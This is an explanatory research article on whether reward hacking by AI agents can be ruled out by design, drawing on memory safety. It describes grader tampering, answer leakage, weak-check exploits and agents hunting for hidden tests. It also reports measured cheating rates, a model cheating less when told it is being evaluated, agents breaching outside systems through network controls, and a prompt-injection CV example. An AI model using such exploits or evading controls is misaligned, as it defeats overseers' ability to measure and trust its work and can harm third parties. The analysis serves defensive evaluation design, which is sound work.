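# Can reward exploits be ruled out as a class, as memory safety rules out memory errors?

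## What is a reward exploit, and what would it mean to remove a class of them?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, to complete a task. Developers train agents, and evaluators test them, on large collections of tasks that a computer scores automatically. A reward exploit is a way for an agent to get a high score without doing what the people who set the task wanted, and researchers call the use of one reward hacking. The problem is older than today's agents, which are mostly language models with access to tools. It has become more pressing with them because an agent that can write and run code has many more ways to find a solution nobody intended, as Hamin and Edelman (2025) point out in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US standards agency NIST.

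Training and testing use the same parts. The agent works in an environment, which is everything it acts on during the task, including files, tools and network access. When it stops, it leaves a submission, which is the work it is permitted to hand to the grader. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, is the program, test suite or model that computes the reward, a number for that attempt. The intended task is what the designers wanted done, and it is not itself one of these parts. The designers give the agent an instruction in English and hope that the reward is high only when the agent has done what they meant.

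Agents learn from these numbers by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding agents, the tasks often come from real software repositories, and the reward is a passing test suite, as Gui describes in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). Because the algorithm uses only the number, it reinforces an exploit like any other success, and the exploit becomes a habit. In testing, evaluators do not adjust the model. They run it on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and treat the total score as a measure of ability. An exploit during testing inflates the score and makes comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the intent of the instructions is at a disadvantage against one that does not.

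OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its score, which was an accurate count of targets hit, was on average about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

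### One task, four ways to score

Coding tasks give an agent more options than the lagoon did. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long engineering tasks in software repositories. One task concerns ABS, a small scripting language in which a slice picks out part of a string or list. The agent must extend the interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that slices accept a step, as they do in Python. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must return `"ace"`, which is every second character, and a step of -1 must run through the string backwards. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) use this task in *Who Grades the Agent?* to explain SplitBench, their system for grading coding agents. They count 12 tests of the new feature in DeepSWE, containing 109 inputs, each with an expected result. The agent is not meant to see these tests.

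The honest way to score is to implement slicing. The agent changes the interpreter to work out which positions a slice covers and collect the characters there. The tests then pass because the interpreter slices any string correctly, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, which gives `"ace"`.

A second way is to make the test runner report success regardless of what the interpreter does. DeepSWE runs its tests in a separate environment, but it first copies in the agent's changes, including any files the agent added. In one attack on tasks of this kind, Houlamy and colleagues submitted an extra test file that prints a pass for every expected test, and the original grader accepted it. The designers had assumed that a report of passing tests comes from the tests, but this one came from the agent's own file. This is grader tampering, an exploit that alters the grading process by a route other than an honest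 submission.

Or the agent could get hold of the expected values and copy them. For example, it could find `"ace"` in the hidden tests and add a line to the interpreter that returns `"ace"` whenever the input is exactly `"abcdef"[::2]`. A table of 109 such entries would cover every test of the feature. The grading is unchanged, the tests run and pass, and the report is true, but the assumption that the agent did not have the answers is false. This kind of exploit is called answer leakage. It can happen even if no one has left a file of answers within the agent's reach. Houlamy and colleagues collect cases from earlier investigations, including a model that inspected the internal state of the running program to retrieve an answer the scorer had already calculated, and another that copied the official fix from the repository's stored history.

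The last way is to exploit a weak check, which is a criterion that accepts work that does not do the intended task, even when nobody has tampered with or leaked anything. For the slicing task, this is hypothetical. Suppose that every test sliced a string from beginning to end, as the example does. An agent could pass by supporting steps for that case alone and ignoring any start or end position. Someone who later wrote `"abcdef"[1:5:2]` would get `"ace"` again instead of the correct `"bd"`. The faulty assumption this time is that work that passes these tests does the task.

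Weak checks are fairly common in practice. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent must count the tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in a dataset and write the count to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. When Houlamy and colleagues had an agent attack this test, the agent wrote a file containing every number below ten million. The boat race is another example, because points for targets were a weak check on finishing the race.

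None of these definitions refers to what the agent was trying to do. A half-finished slicing routine that an agent submits in good faith passes a weak check as easily as one written to exploit it, and the reward is equally wrong. For evaluations, Hamin and Edelman likewise judge a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was breaking an expectation.

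The line between answer leakage and weak checks is also less clear than it looks in the example. No finite list of tests fully specifies slicing. A table of 109 entries passes all 109 tests wherever the entries came from, so in a strict sense every such test suite is a weak check. It works in practice because an agent that does not know the inputs has little choice but to write real slicing code to pass every test. Houlamy and colleagues say that if a task is well tested, producing the right outputs for unseen inputs means solving the task. The tests therefore depend partly on secrecy, and a leak can turn an adequate set into a weak one.

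### How often agents do this

Agents from the leading developers now cheat on evaluations often enough to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string in a simulated environment without breaking set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to break those rules. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. These rates include failed attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the attempts can miss some.

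Cheating rates vary more among newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the models added in November 2026, that share is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

There is some reason to doubt that a rate of 0.8% means training will soon make this question moot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it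 tentative. But if the effect is real, a low score on a cheating test partly measures how well the model recognises such tests.

A reward exploit can also affect more than the score. In July 2026, while searching for material related to their tasks, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

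### Fixing one exploit and excluding a class

Suppose the maintainers of the slicing task discover the trick with the extra test file. They can patch the grader to delete any test files that come with a submission, which stops that trick but doesn't change what made it possible. The modified interpreter still runs inside the test program, because the tests have to call it, and from there the agent's code can interfere with the report directly. Someone will have to discover that exploit too and write another patch.

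There is evidence that finding and patching exploits can go on for some time. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for ways to cheat benchmarks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. After a coding agent did a round of patching based on what BenchJack had found, BenchJack still had working exploits against two of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified (which tests agents on fixing real software bugs). Wang and colleagues blame the exploits on design choices, such as letting the agent share an environment with the program that evaluates it, and they argue that benchmarks must be secure by design.

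Gui shows the same pressure from the agent's side. The study's environment contained no copy of the answer, but nearly every model tested looked for one, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the repository's history for the official fix, then the underlying storage of git (the program that keeps the history), then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Cleaning up only the visible history would have blocked the first search but perhaps not the second. Because the answer was absent altogether, the models could not find it however many places they searched. An exploit can therefore be made impossible without making the agent stop trying.

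Catching exploits as they appear is also less effective when agents work in groups, because an exploit that the grader detects and rejects may still spread if other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it, even when it was labeled "rejected".

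The alternative to patching exploits one at a time is to enforce a condition under which none of them can work. An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of every run. It is a class-eliminating property if enforcing it makes a whole family of flaws impossible, including flaws that nobody has found yet. "Delete submitted test files" is a patch because it blocks only one trick. "Nothing the agent produces can change how the grader reaches its verdict, except through the content of the submission" has the right form for a class-eliminating property, because it doesn't depend on which trick the agent tries. It is unclear whether anyone can enforce it on a grader that has to run the agent's code. The reason to ask for such a property is the success of memory safety in software security, a rule about which parts of a computer's memory a program may touch.

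The question is whether there is a condition, stated once for all tasks, whose enforcement makes some or all reward exploits impossible. Such a condition cannot refer to details of particular tasks, such as slices, tokens, or boats. This restriction seems workable for grader tampering and answer leakage, because both depend on what the agent can alter and read, and an engineer could set those limits without knowing what the task is. Weak checks are harder to rule out this way. To reject an interpreter that returns `"ace"` for `"abcdef"[1:5:2]`, someone must have specified what a slice with a start and an end should return, and that depends on the task.

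## How did memory safety remove a class of flaws, and which flaws have resisted?

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. A program that needs somewhere to keep data asks for a block of adjacent cells, and a component called the allocator picks a free block and returns a pointer to it. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, a pointer is in effect the number of a cell. The program can add to that number, or keep it for later, and nothing checks that it still refers to the block it came from. This short piece of C contains two mistakes:

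```
char *name = malloc(8);    // ask for a block of 8 cells
char *role = malloc(8);    // ask for another
strcpy(role, "guest");
strcpy(name, input);       // copy in whatever the user typed

free(name);                // give the first block back
char *key = malloc(8);     // ask for a new block
strcpy(name, input2);      // write through the old pointer
```

The first mistake is a buffer overflow. The fourth line copies the user's text without checking its length. Suppose the allocator put the `role` block directly after the `name` block, and a guest types any eight characters followed by `admin`. The first eight characters fill `name` and the rest go into `role`, which makes the guest an administrator. The second mistake is a use-after-free. After the program frees the first block, the allocator may reuse the same cells for `key`. If it does, the last line overwrites the key with text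 the user chose, because the old pointer still works.

Overflows that only read memory are dangerous too. Heartbleed, an attack on the encryption library OpenSSL, read past the end of a buffer and stole sensitive data from unrelated parts of the program. *Memory Errors and Memory Safety* (van Oorschot, 2023) reports that 65–70% or more of reported vulnerabilities at the major makers of operating systems and browsers involved memory errors. At Microsoft, the share stayed near 70% for a dozen years while the company fixed such bugs one at a time.

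### One idea behind the list

People usually define memory safety by listing the errors it excludes, such as buffer overflow, use-after-free, and freeing the same block twice. In 2014, the computer scientist Michael Hicks called this unsatisfying because a definition should imply that these errors are absent, not just list them. He asked, "What is the idea that unifies these errors?" (quoted in Askarov's 2026 slides for *The Downgrading Semantics of Memory Safety*). A list covers only the errors that somebody has already thought of, so it has the same weakness as a series of patches.

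*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) raises two more objections to defining memory safety by a list of errors. First, programmers disagree about what belongs on the list, since many working C programs rely on pointer tricks that the C standard leaves undefined, which means the compiler may do anything with them. Second, the danger in C comes from what can happen after an error. A Java program can also try to read past the end of an array, but the outcome is predictable. In C, the outcome depends on details such as how the compiler laid out the memory, and attackers can often exploit that.

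Their unifying idea is that code can neither affect nor be affected by memory it cannot reach. Code can reach whatever memory it gets to by starting from its own variables and following pointers. For example, a browser might use somebody else's JPEG decoder. If the decoder holds no pointer that leads to the browser's list of trusted websites, it cannot change that list, however buggy or malicious it is. The browser's programmers can establish this by checking which pointers they pass to the decoder, without reading the decoder's code.

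Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues prove this for a small language in which a pointer is a pair (*i*, *n*), where *i* identifies a block and *n* is a position inside it. Arithmetic can change *n* but never *i*. Every new block gets an identifier that appears nowhere else, and programs can neither see nor invent identifiers. Any access outside a live block stops the program. In the example above, `name` would be (1, 0) and `role` would be (2, 0). The overflow would be a write to (1, 8), which is outside block 1, so it would stop the program instead of changing `role`. After `free(name)`, block 1 is no longer live and `key` gets block 3, so using the old pointer also stops the program.

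The formal result is a form of noninterference, the property that changing one part of a system cannot change what happens in another part. Let *c* be a piece of code and *s* the part of the program's state it starts from, including every variable that *c* uses. Let *u* and *v* be two alternative versions of the rest of memory, both unreachable, which means that no block identifier anywhere in *s* belongs to a block in *u* or *v*:

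```
ids(s) ∩ blocks(u) = ∅     and     ids(s) ∩ blocks(v) = ∅
```

Write ⟦c⟧(s ∪ u) for the outcome of running *c* when memory consists of *s* and *u* together. Now compare the run with *u* to the run with *v*. Either both go on forever, or both stop with an error, or both finish, and in that case there is a single result *r* such that

```
⟦c⟧(s ∪ u) = π₁·r ∪ u
⟦c⟧(s ∪ v) = π₂·r ∪ v
```

Here π₁ and π₂ only rename block identifiers, because new blocks may get different ones in the two runs. These lines guarantee integrity, meaning that the unreachable memory is unchanged after the run. They also guarantee secrecy, because the result *r* is the same whichever version of that memory was present and so carries no information about it. A grader would need integrity to prevent tampering and secrecy to prevent answer leakage.

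No real system strictly satisfies this theorem, as Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues point out. Real memory is finite, so a failed request for a block can reveal something about how much memory the unreachable part is using. Timing can reveal more. Some languages hand out new blocks without clearing them, so the blocks may still contain old secrets. Others let a program convert a pointer into an ordinary number, which can depend on the layout of everything else in memory. Allowing this conversion destroys secrecy but preserves integrity. A separate theorem shows that if the code finishes, *u* is still unchanged, although *r* may now depend on it. Losing secrecy can still threaten integrity indirectly. If the unreachable memory holds a password, code that obtains the password may be able to use it to change things it could not reach before.

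Hansen, Larsen and Askarov (2025), in *The downgrading semantics of memory safety*, start from conditions closer to C, with finite memory and pointers that are plain numbers. Their rule is that a program must not depend on how the allocator makes its choices. Picture a run in progress, and let *A*ᵢ be the set of all allocators that would have led to the same events up to step *i*. At an ordinary step, such as printing something, this set must not shrink:

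```
Aᵢ ⊇ Aᵢ₋₁
```

A program that asks for a block and prints its address breaks the rule, because anyone who sees the number 1000 can exclude every allocator that would have put the block elsewhere. The overflow also breaks it if the program later prints `role`, since the output depends on where the allocator placed that block. The program is allowed to shrink the set of possible allocators in only two kinds of step, a request for memory (which can fail) and an explicit conversion of a pointer to a number. It may not use either one to pass on other facts about the allocator.

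Hansen and colleagues presented this definition at a programming-languages conference in June 2026, about thirty years after Java was released. Engineers evidently did not need to agree on the exact boundary of memory safety before enforcing it. As *Some thoughts on memory safety* points out, they could enforce stricter conditions well inside the boundary. Its author admits to not knowing where the boundary is.

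### Safety belongs to whatever runs the program

The programmer matklad argues in *Memory Safety Is …* (December 2025) that many definitions of memory safety describe the wrong kind of thing. In this view, memory safety is a property of an implementation, meaning the compiler or interpreter that makes a language's programs run on an actual machine. To illustrate this, matklad invents Lil-C, a language identical to C except that a program must stop wherever C leaves the behaviour undefined. Lil-C is safe on paper and can run every C program ever written, but it makes nobody safer until someone builds an implementation that stops programs at those points.

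The definition that matklad then offers, a little reluctantly, compares what a program does with what its source code means. Write *I*(*P*) for the program that implementation *I* produces from source code *P*. The implementation is memory safe if, for every *P* and every behaviour *B*,

```
B ∈ behaviours(I(P))   implies   B ∈ behaviours(P)  or  B = crash
```

So even a buggy program can do only what its source code allows, or crash. An implementation that immediately crashes every program is also safe in this sense, which matklad regards as correct, so safety doesn't guarantee usefulness.

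Fil-C, the useful counterpart of Lil-C, is an implementation of C that does enforce memory safety. According to LWN, it can compile an entire Linux user space (the programs that run on top of the operating system's core), though the more complex programs need some modifications. *Endangered by the language but saved by the compiler* (2026) supports this approach with machine-checked proofs showing how a compiler and a suitable machine can protect a component written in an unsafe, C-like language from arbitrary untrusted code that runs alongside it.

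If matklad is right, writing a rule down achieves very little by itself. An instruction that tells an agent not to read the hidden tests is a Lil-C sort of rule. Building a system in which the forbidden action cannot happen is harder, but it has to be done only once, and it then covers every program that runs on the system.

Memory safety rules out memory errors only at the level where it applies. *Some thoughts on memory safety* gives the example of a buggy C program compiled to WebAssembly, a format for code that runs inside a virtual machine. The program can still overflow its own buffers and corrupt its own data, but it cannot access the memory of the virtual machine around it. The execution is therefore memory safe for the virtual machine but not for the C program, and an engineer who wants to protect something has to know which level it is on.

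### How a compiler enforces the rule, and what it rejects

No method can inspect every program before it runs and reject exactly those that could make a memory error. For any program *P* that makes no memory errors, one can build a second program that runs *P* and then writes outside a block of memory. The second program makes a memory error if and only if *P* finishes. A checker that was always right about memory safety could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Memory safety is thus undecidable in general. It can be decidable for limited classes of programs, and *Deciding Memory Safety for Single-Pass Heap-Manipulating Programs* (2019) gives an exact procedure for one such class, but a general-purpose language cannot restrict its users that much.

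A language's designers can choose whether its checker errs by accepting some unsafe programs or by rejecting some safe ones. A conservative checker accepts a program only if it can show that the program is safe, so it rejects some safe programs.

Rust, a language that competes directly with C and C++, does this through ownership. Every value has one owner at a time, and the compiler frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow a reference to the value, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the value. A Rust version of the use-after-free above would not compile. The compiler also rejects code that holds a reference that can modify a value while any other reference to the same value is in use. This second rule prevents real errors but also excludes some harmless code. For example, a function can safely hold modifiable references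 to the first and second elements of an array at once, because the elements don't overlap. Rust's compiler rejects the function because it doesn't distinguish the two positions.

Other errors can be caught only when the program runs. If an array index comes from user input, no compiler can determine in advance whether it will be in range, so the compiler adds a check against the array's length that stops the program if the index is too large. Van Oorschot (2023), in a companion article on Java and Rust, describes type-safe languages in general as combining compile-time checks with run-time checks that trap the errors the compiler misses.

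Both kinds of check are narrower than the theorem they support. Noninterference compares two runs of a program, so watching one run can't establish that it holds. The small language of Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues instead enforces a local condition, that each access through a pointer must fall inside a live block. A single access is enough to reveal a violation. A proof shows that this local condition guarantees noninterference, and the proof doesn't have to be repeated when the program runs.

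But the local condition has to cover every way of accessing memory, and it is easy to leave one out. *There is no memory safety without thread safety* (2025) points to data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordinating. A race can break memory safety even in a language that checks every access for overflow and use-after-free. The post concludes that the property programmers really want is the absence of all undefined behaviour.

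Finally, the language has to allow legitimate code that the checker can't approve. Rust does this with the keyword `unsafe`, which marks a block of code where the compiler permits some operations it can't verify and the programmer is responsible for their safety. An operating system needs `unsafe` to control hardware and call existing C code. Rust's standard library uses it too. Its function for splitting an array into two parts that can be modified separately solves the problem with the two elements, but it contains an `unsafe` block.

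### The results on Android

Google has published some of the best evidence on the effects of memory safety, because Android contains large amounts of both old and new code. The company began writing new Android components in Rust without trying to replace all its C and C++. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025, they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The share usually cited for the industry is 70%, which Android exceeded from 2019 to 2021.

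Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million lines. Chance alone cannot account for a gap this large, even though the Rust figure rests on a single case. At the usual 95% confidence, one observed case allows an expected number of at most about 5.6, or about 1.1 per million lines, and the C and C++ figure would still be around 900 times higher. The comparison calls for caution mainly because both figures count only flaws that people have found, and people have had less time to search the younger Rust code.

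The one case was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Google found it before release. An attacker could not have exploited it on most devices anyway, because Android's default allocator surrounds larger blocks of memory with regions the program may not access, and the overflow would have run into one and crashed the program. About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks. In Vander Stoep's data, even those lines appear to have far fewer memory errors than lines of ordinary C or C++, perhaps because the compiler still applies most of its checks and reviewers look at such code more closely.

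Rust's strict rules apparently did not slow programmers down at Google. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes at about a quarter of the C++ rate. These comparisons come from one company, whose teams may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work, so they don't prove that Rust caused the difference. But they make it hard to argue that enforcement hindered much legitimate work.

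### The flaws that remained

In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced that its AI-powered scanner had found several memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard library. Some of them allow a program written entirely in safe Rust to cause undefined behaviour. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces them to `unsafe` code that wrongly relies on other code not panicking (stopping abruptly on an error), on user-supplied code being correct, or on the underlying system behaving as expected. This confirms that the number of known flaws depends partly on how hard people have looked. It also shows that `unsafe` code is the place to look, because the guarantee for millions of lines of safe code rests on a much smaller amount of code that the compiler cannot verify, and a mistake there can affect everything built on it.

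Some ways of corrupting memory bypass the compiler. Linux presents each program's own memory as a file, `/proc/self/mem`, and safe Rust allows programs to write to files. A program can therefore open that file and overwrite any part of itself. Rust's documentation treats the file as external to the program, which is defensible, but writing to it still changes the program's memory.

The rule never covered a much larger group of flaws. corrode, a site about Rust, discusses an audit of system tools written in Rust, where the most common bugs concerned file paths. A tool checks that a path is harmless, then acts on the file there. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces part of the path with a link to somewhere else, so the tool acts on a file it never checked. Every memory access in this attack is valid. Because of these bugs, Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the older GNU versions of the commands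 that copy, move and delete files.

Programmers can even recreate the old errors in memory-safe code. *Some thoughts on memory safety* describes a Rust program that keeps its objects in a list and refers to them by their position. The program deletes object 7, puts a new object in the free slot, and then uses a position number it had saved for the old object. It gets the wrong object, as in a use-after-free. The compiler doesn't catch the error because position 7 is still inside the list and nothing in the code marks the saved 7 as standing for the deleted object.

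*Defining the memory safe problem* acknowledges that languages do not address logic flaws. It mentions the theory that safer languages reduce these flaws indirectly, by letting programmers express themselves better, but finds no empirical support for it. Google's figures on withdrawn changes now provide a little support, although most faulty changes are not security flaws.

### Instructions, data and intentions

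SQL injection is another class of flaw that engineers have largely removed. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a website looks up users by pasting what a visitor types into a query:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '<input>'
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` changes the condition to `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is always true, so the database returns every user. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?` and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database parses the instruction before it uses the text, so it can only look for a user named `' OR '1'='1`.

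Like memory safety, this fix doesn't depend on what the website does or which attack someone attempts. But it has no effect until people use it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the problem was first described, and became rare only after years of breaches had led to better defaults.

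Flaws in business logic have no comparable remedy. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who forgets to check that only administrators can open the administrators' page, which can happen in any language. A framework that requires every page to have an access rule would catch the forgotten check, but not a rule that admits the wrong people. The computer opens a page of salaries in the same way for a salesperson as for the head of personnel. Whether the salesperson's access is a flaw depends on what the company intended, and the company has to state that before any mechanism can enforce it.

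Prompt injection is the disputed case. A language model receives its developer's instructions and other people's text in one prompt, so an attacker can hide instructions in the text. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to judge whether CVs meet the requirements. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for an interview. David C thinks it is dangerous to compare this to SQL injection, despite the resemblance. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database can process instructions and data separately, whereas a model predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to some parts of the text or mark others as data. A filter for known phrases is hopeless because there are endless ways to rephrase them. David C concludes that prompt injection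 may never have a complete fix.

Even so, a system's designers can limit what a fooled model is able to do, as David C also recommends. In one simple version, a model that reads text from some person drops to that person's privileges. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email then loses access to the tools that send messages or delete files, since the stranger has no right to use them. Ordinary software enforces this without needing to detect the attack or understand the email. The restriction rules out damage done through tools as a class, however persuasive the hidden text is.

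Confinement helps the recruiter less. Even if designers take away all of the model's tools and let it answer only yes or no, the hidden text can still turn a no into a yes, and the recruiter is relying on that answer. Confinement blocks harmful actions that the task does not need, but it cannot block a wrong answer given through the one channel the task requires. It also makes an assistant less useful, for example by preventing it from replying to an email after reading it.

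### Five tests for a class-eliminating property

Memory safety and parameterised queries succeeded, while rules for business logic and prompt injection have had partial success at most. The differences suggest five tests for any property proposed against reward exploits.

1. It makes no reference to what a program is for. The condition on pointers is the same in a browser as in a banking system, so engineers can build the enforcement once. They also give something up. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* notes that code without undefined behaviour is memory safe but not necessarily correct, and a memory-safe program may well compute the wrong salary.

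2. Its violations are recognisable from the execution. When a program writes to (1, 8), the machine already has what it needs to see that block 1 has no such cell. When a salesperson opens the salaries page, it doesn't, unless someone has told it who is entitled to look.

3. Engineers can enforce it without rejecting much legitimate work. An implementation that crashes every program is perfectly safe. Rust rejects some harmless programs but lets programmers rewrite them or use `unsafe`, and Android needs the latter for about 4% of its Rust code. The email assistant that can't reply does worse on this test.

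4. It holds against an adaptive adversary, one that observes what fails and tries something else. Some systems approximate memory safety by giving each block one of only 16 tags and checking that pointer and block match. That catches most accidents. But if tags are random, a bad pointer matches by luck one time in 16, and an attacker who can try 50 times succeeds at least once with a probability of about 96%. Training puts similar pressure on a grader even if the agent has no hostile intent, because it reinforces whatever happens to score.

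5. It covers a large share of real flaws. Memory errors were about 70% of the reported vulnerabilities at the large vendors, which justified decades of work and a new language. The same effort against a class that made up 2% would have left security about where it was.

Memory safety doesn't fully pass these tests either. `unsafe` blocks, `/proc/self/mem` and bugs in the standard library can still let memory errors through. It was valuable anyway, so a rule against reward exploits could also be valuable if it fell somewhat short on the third, fourth or fifth test. Falling short on the first test is more serious. If a rule has to mention what the task is for, someone must write a new version for every task, and any mistake in that version is itself a weak check that an agent can exploit.

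## Do impossibility theorems about rewards settle the question?

Engineers enforced memory safety even though it is undecidable, so impossibility theorems about rewards may not settle whether exploits can be ruled out as a class. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". If that were true of every kind of exploit, there would be no point in looking for a property that eliminates the whole class, so it is worth checking exactly what these theorems rule out.

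### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares two rewards. The true reward measures how well the agent did the intended task, and the proxy reward is the number that the grader assigns. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions. Write *J*(π) for the average reward that policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

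```
J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)     and     J_true(π) > J_true(π′)
```

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the work worse. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie on either reward doesn't count. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Whether such a pair exists can depend on which policies the agent can follow.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot earns one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen. These rewards are unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because the unrewarded kitchen is never worth more than a room that earns a point. If only the attic earns a point, the rewards are hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which its owner would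 prefer.

Random policies make it much harder to avoid a reversal. Suppose an agent working on the slicing task can finish the feature, write half of it, or do nothing. Half a feature has some value because someone else can complete it, but it fails the tests:

| | Finish | Half | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent always makes the same choice, the true reward and the proxy never rank two policies in opposite orders, because finishing is best on both and the other two choices tie on the proxy. An agent that finishes 40% of the time and does nothing 60% of the time earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on both measures. An agent that always writes half the feature earns 1 in true reward and 0 from the proxy. The random policy therefore has the higher proxy reward and the lower true reward, which makes the pair of rewards hackable.

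Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable. Two rewards are equivalent on a set of policies if they rank those policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial on the set if it gives every policy the same value. Their Theorem 1 applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by sufficiently small changes in the probabilities. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they are equivalent on it. A proxy that ranks the policies even slightly differently from the true reward is therefore either trivial or hackable.

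This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless both rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. In the example, suppose a policy writes half the feature at least 3% of the time. Moving one percentage point of that probability to finishing the feature and two to doing nothing raises the proxy by 0.02 and lowers the true reward by 0.01.

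Such changes also exist near good policies, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of all policies whose scores are within a fixed distance of the best score, however small that distance is. It also holds for policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic.

Their Theorem 2 shows that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The table is an example if the agent must always make the same choice. The original theorem required only that at least two of the policies behave differently, which is not quite enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about errors in an agent's model of its environment, points out the missing condition. If there are only two policies and the true reward prefers one of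 them, a non-trivial proxy must either agree, which makes it equivalent, or prefer the other, which makes it hackable. The same happens in a larger set if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, all lie on one line. The corrected theorem excludes both cases. The correction is minor, and the three fixed choices in the table satisfy the new condition.

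Theorem 2 doesn't apply to language models, because they choose tokens at random, with probabilities that can vary continuously. Theorem 1 may not strictly apply either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion different two-token contexts, and an unrestricted policy could set about 100,000 probabilities in each. That is 10¹⁵ adjustable numbers, more than the number of parameters in today's models, so the policies that one network can represent don't fill any open set. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets of this kind sometimes allow useful unhackable proxies and sometimes don't. It would be unwise to rely on this exception, because a single harmful direction among billions of parameters is enough for a reversal.

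### Hackable pairs without an exploit

A more serious limitation is visible in the table. The policy with the highest proxy reward is to finish every time, which is also the best policy by the true reward. In fact, for any policy,

```
J_true = 2·P(finish) + P(half)   ≥   2·P(finish) = J_proxy
```

The true reward is never below the score, so an agent can't get a high score without doing good work. The pair is hackable even though there is no reward exploit. The reversal happens only because the tests give no credit for half a feature.

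Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" because it treats good behaviour with a low score the same as bad behaviour with a high score. Training is unlikely to find good behaviour that scores low. For example, they say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that hacking is far from guaranteed when a pair is hackable.

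One alternative is a one-sided condition, under which the grader may reject a good submission but never gives a high reward to a bad one. Conservative checkers like Rust's treat programs the same way. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out such a grader. The difficulty is specifying what a bad submission is.

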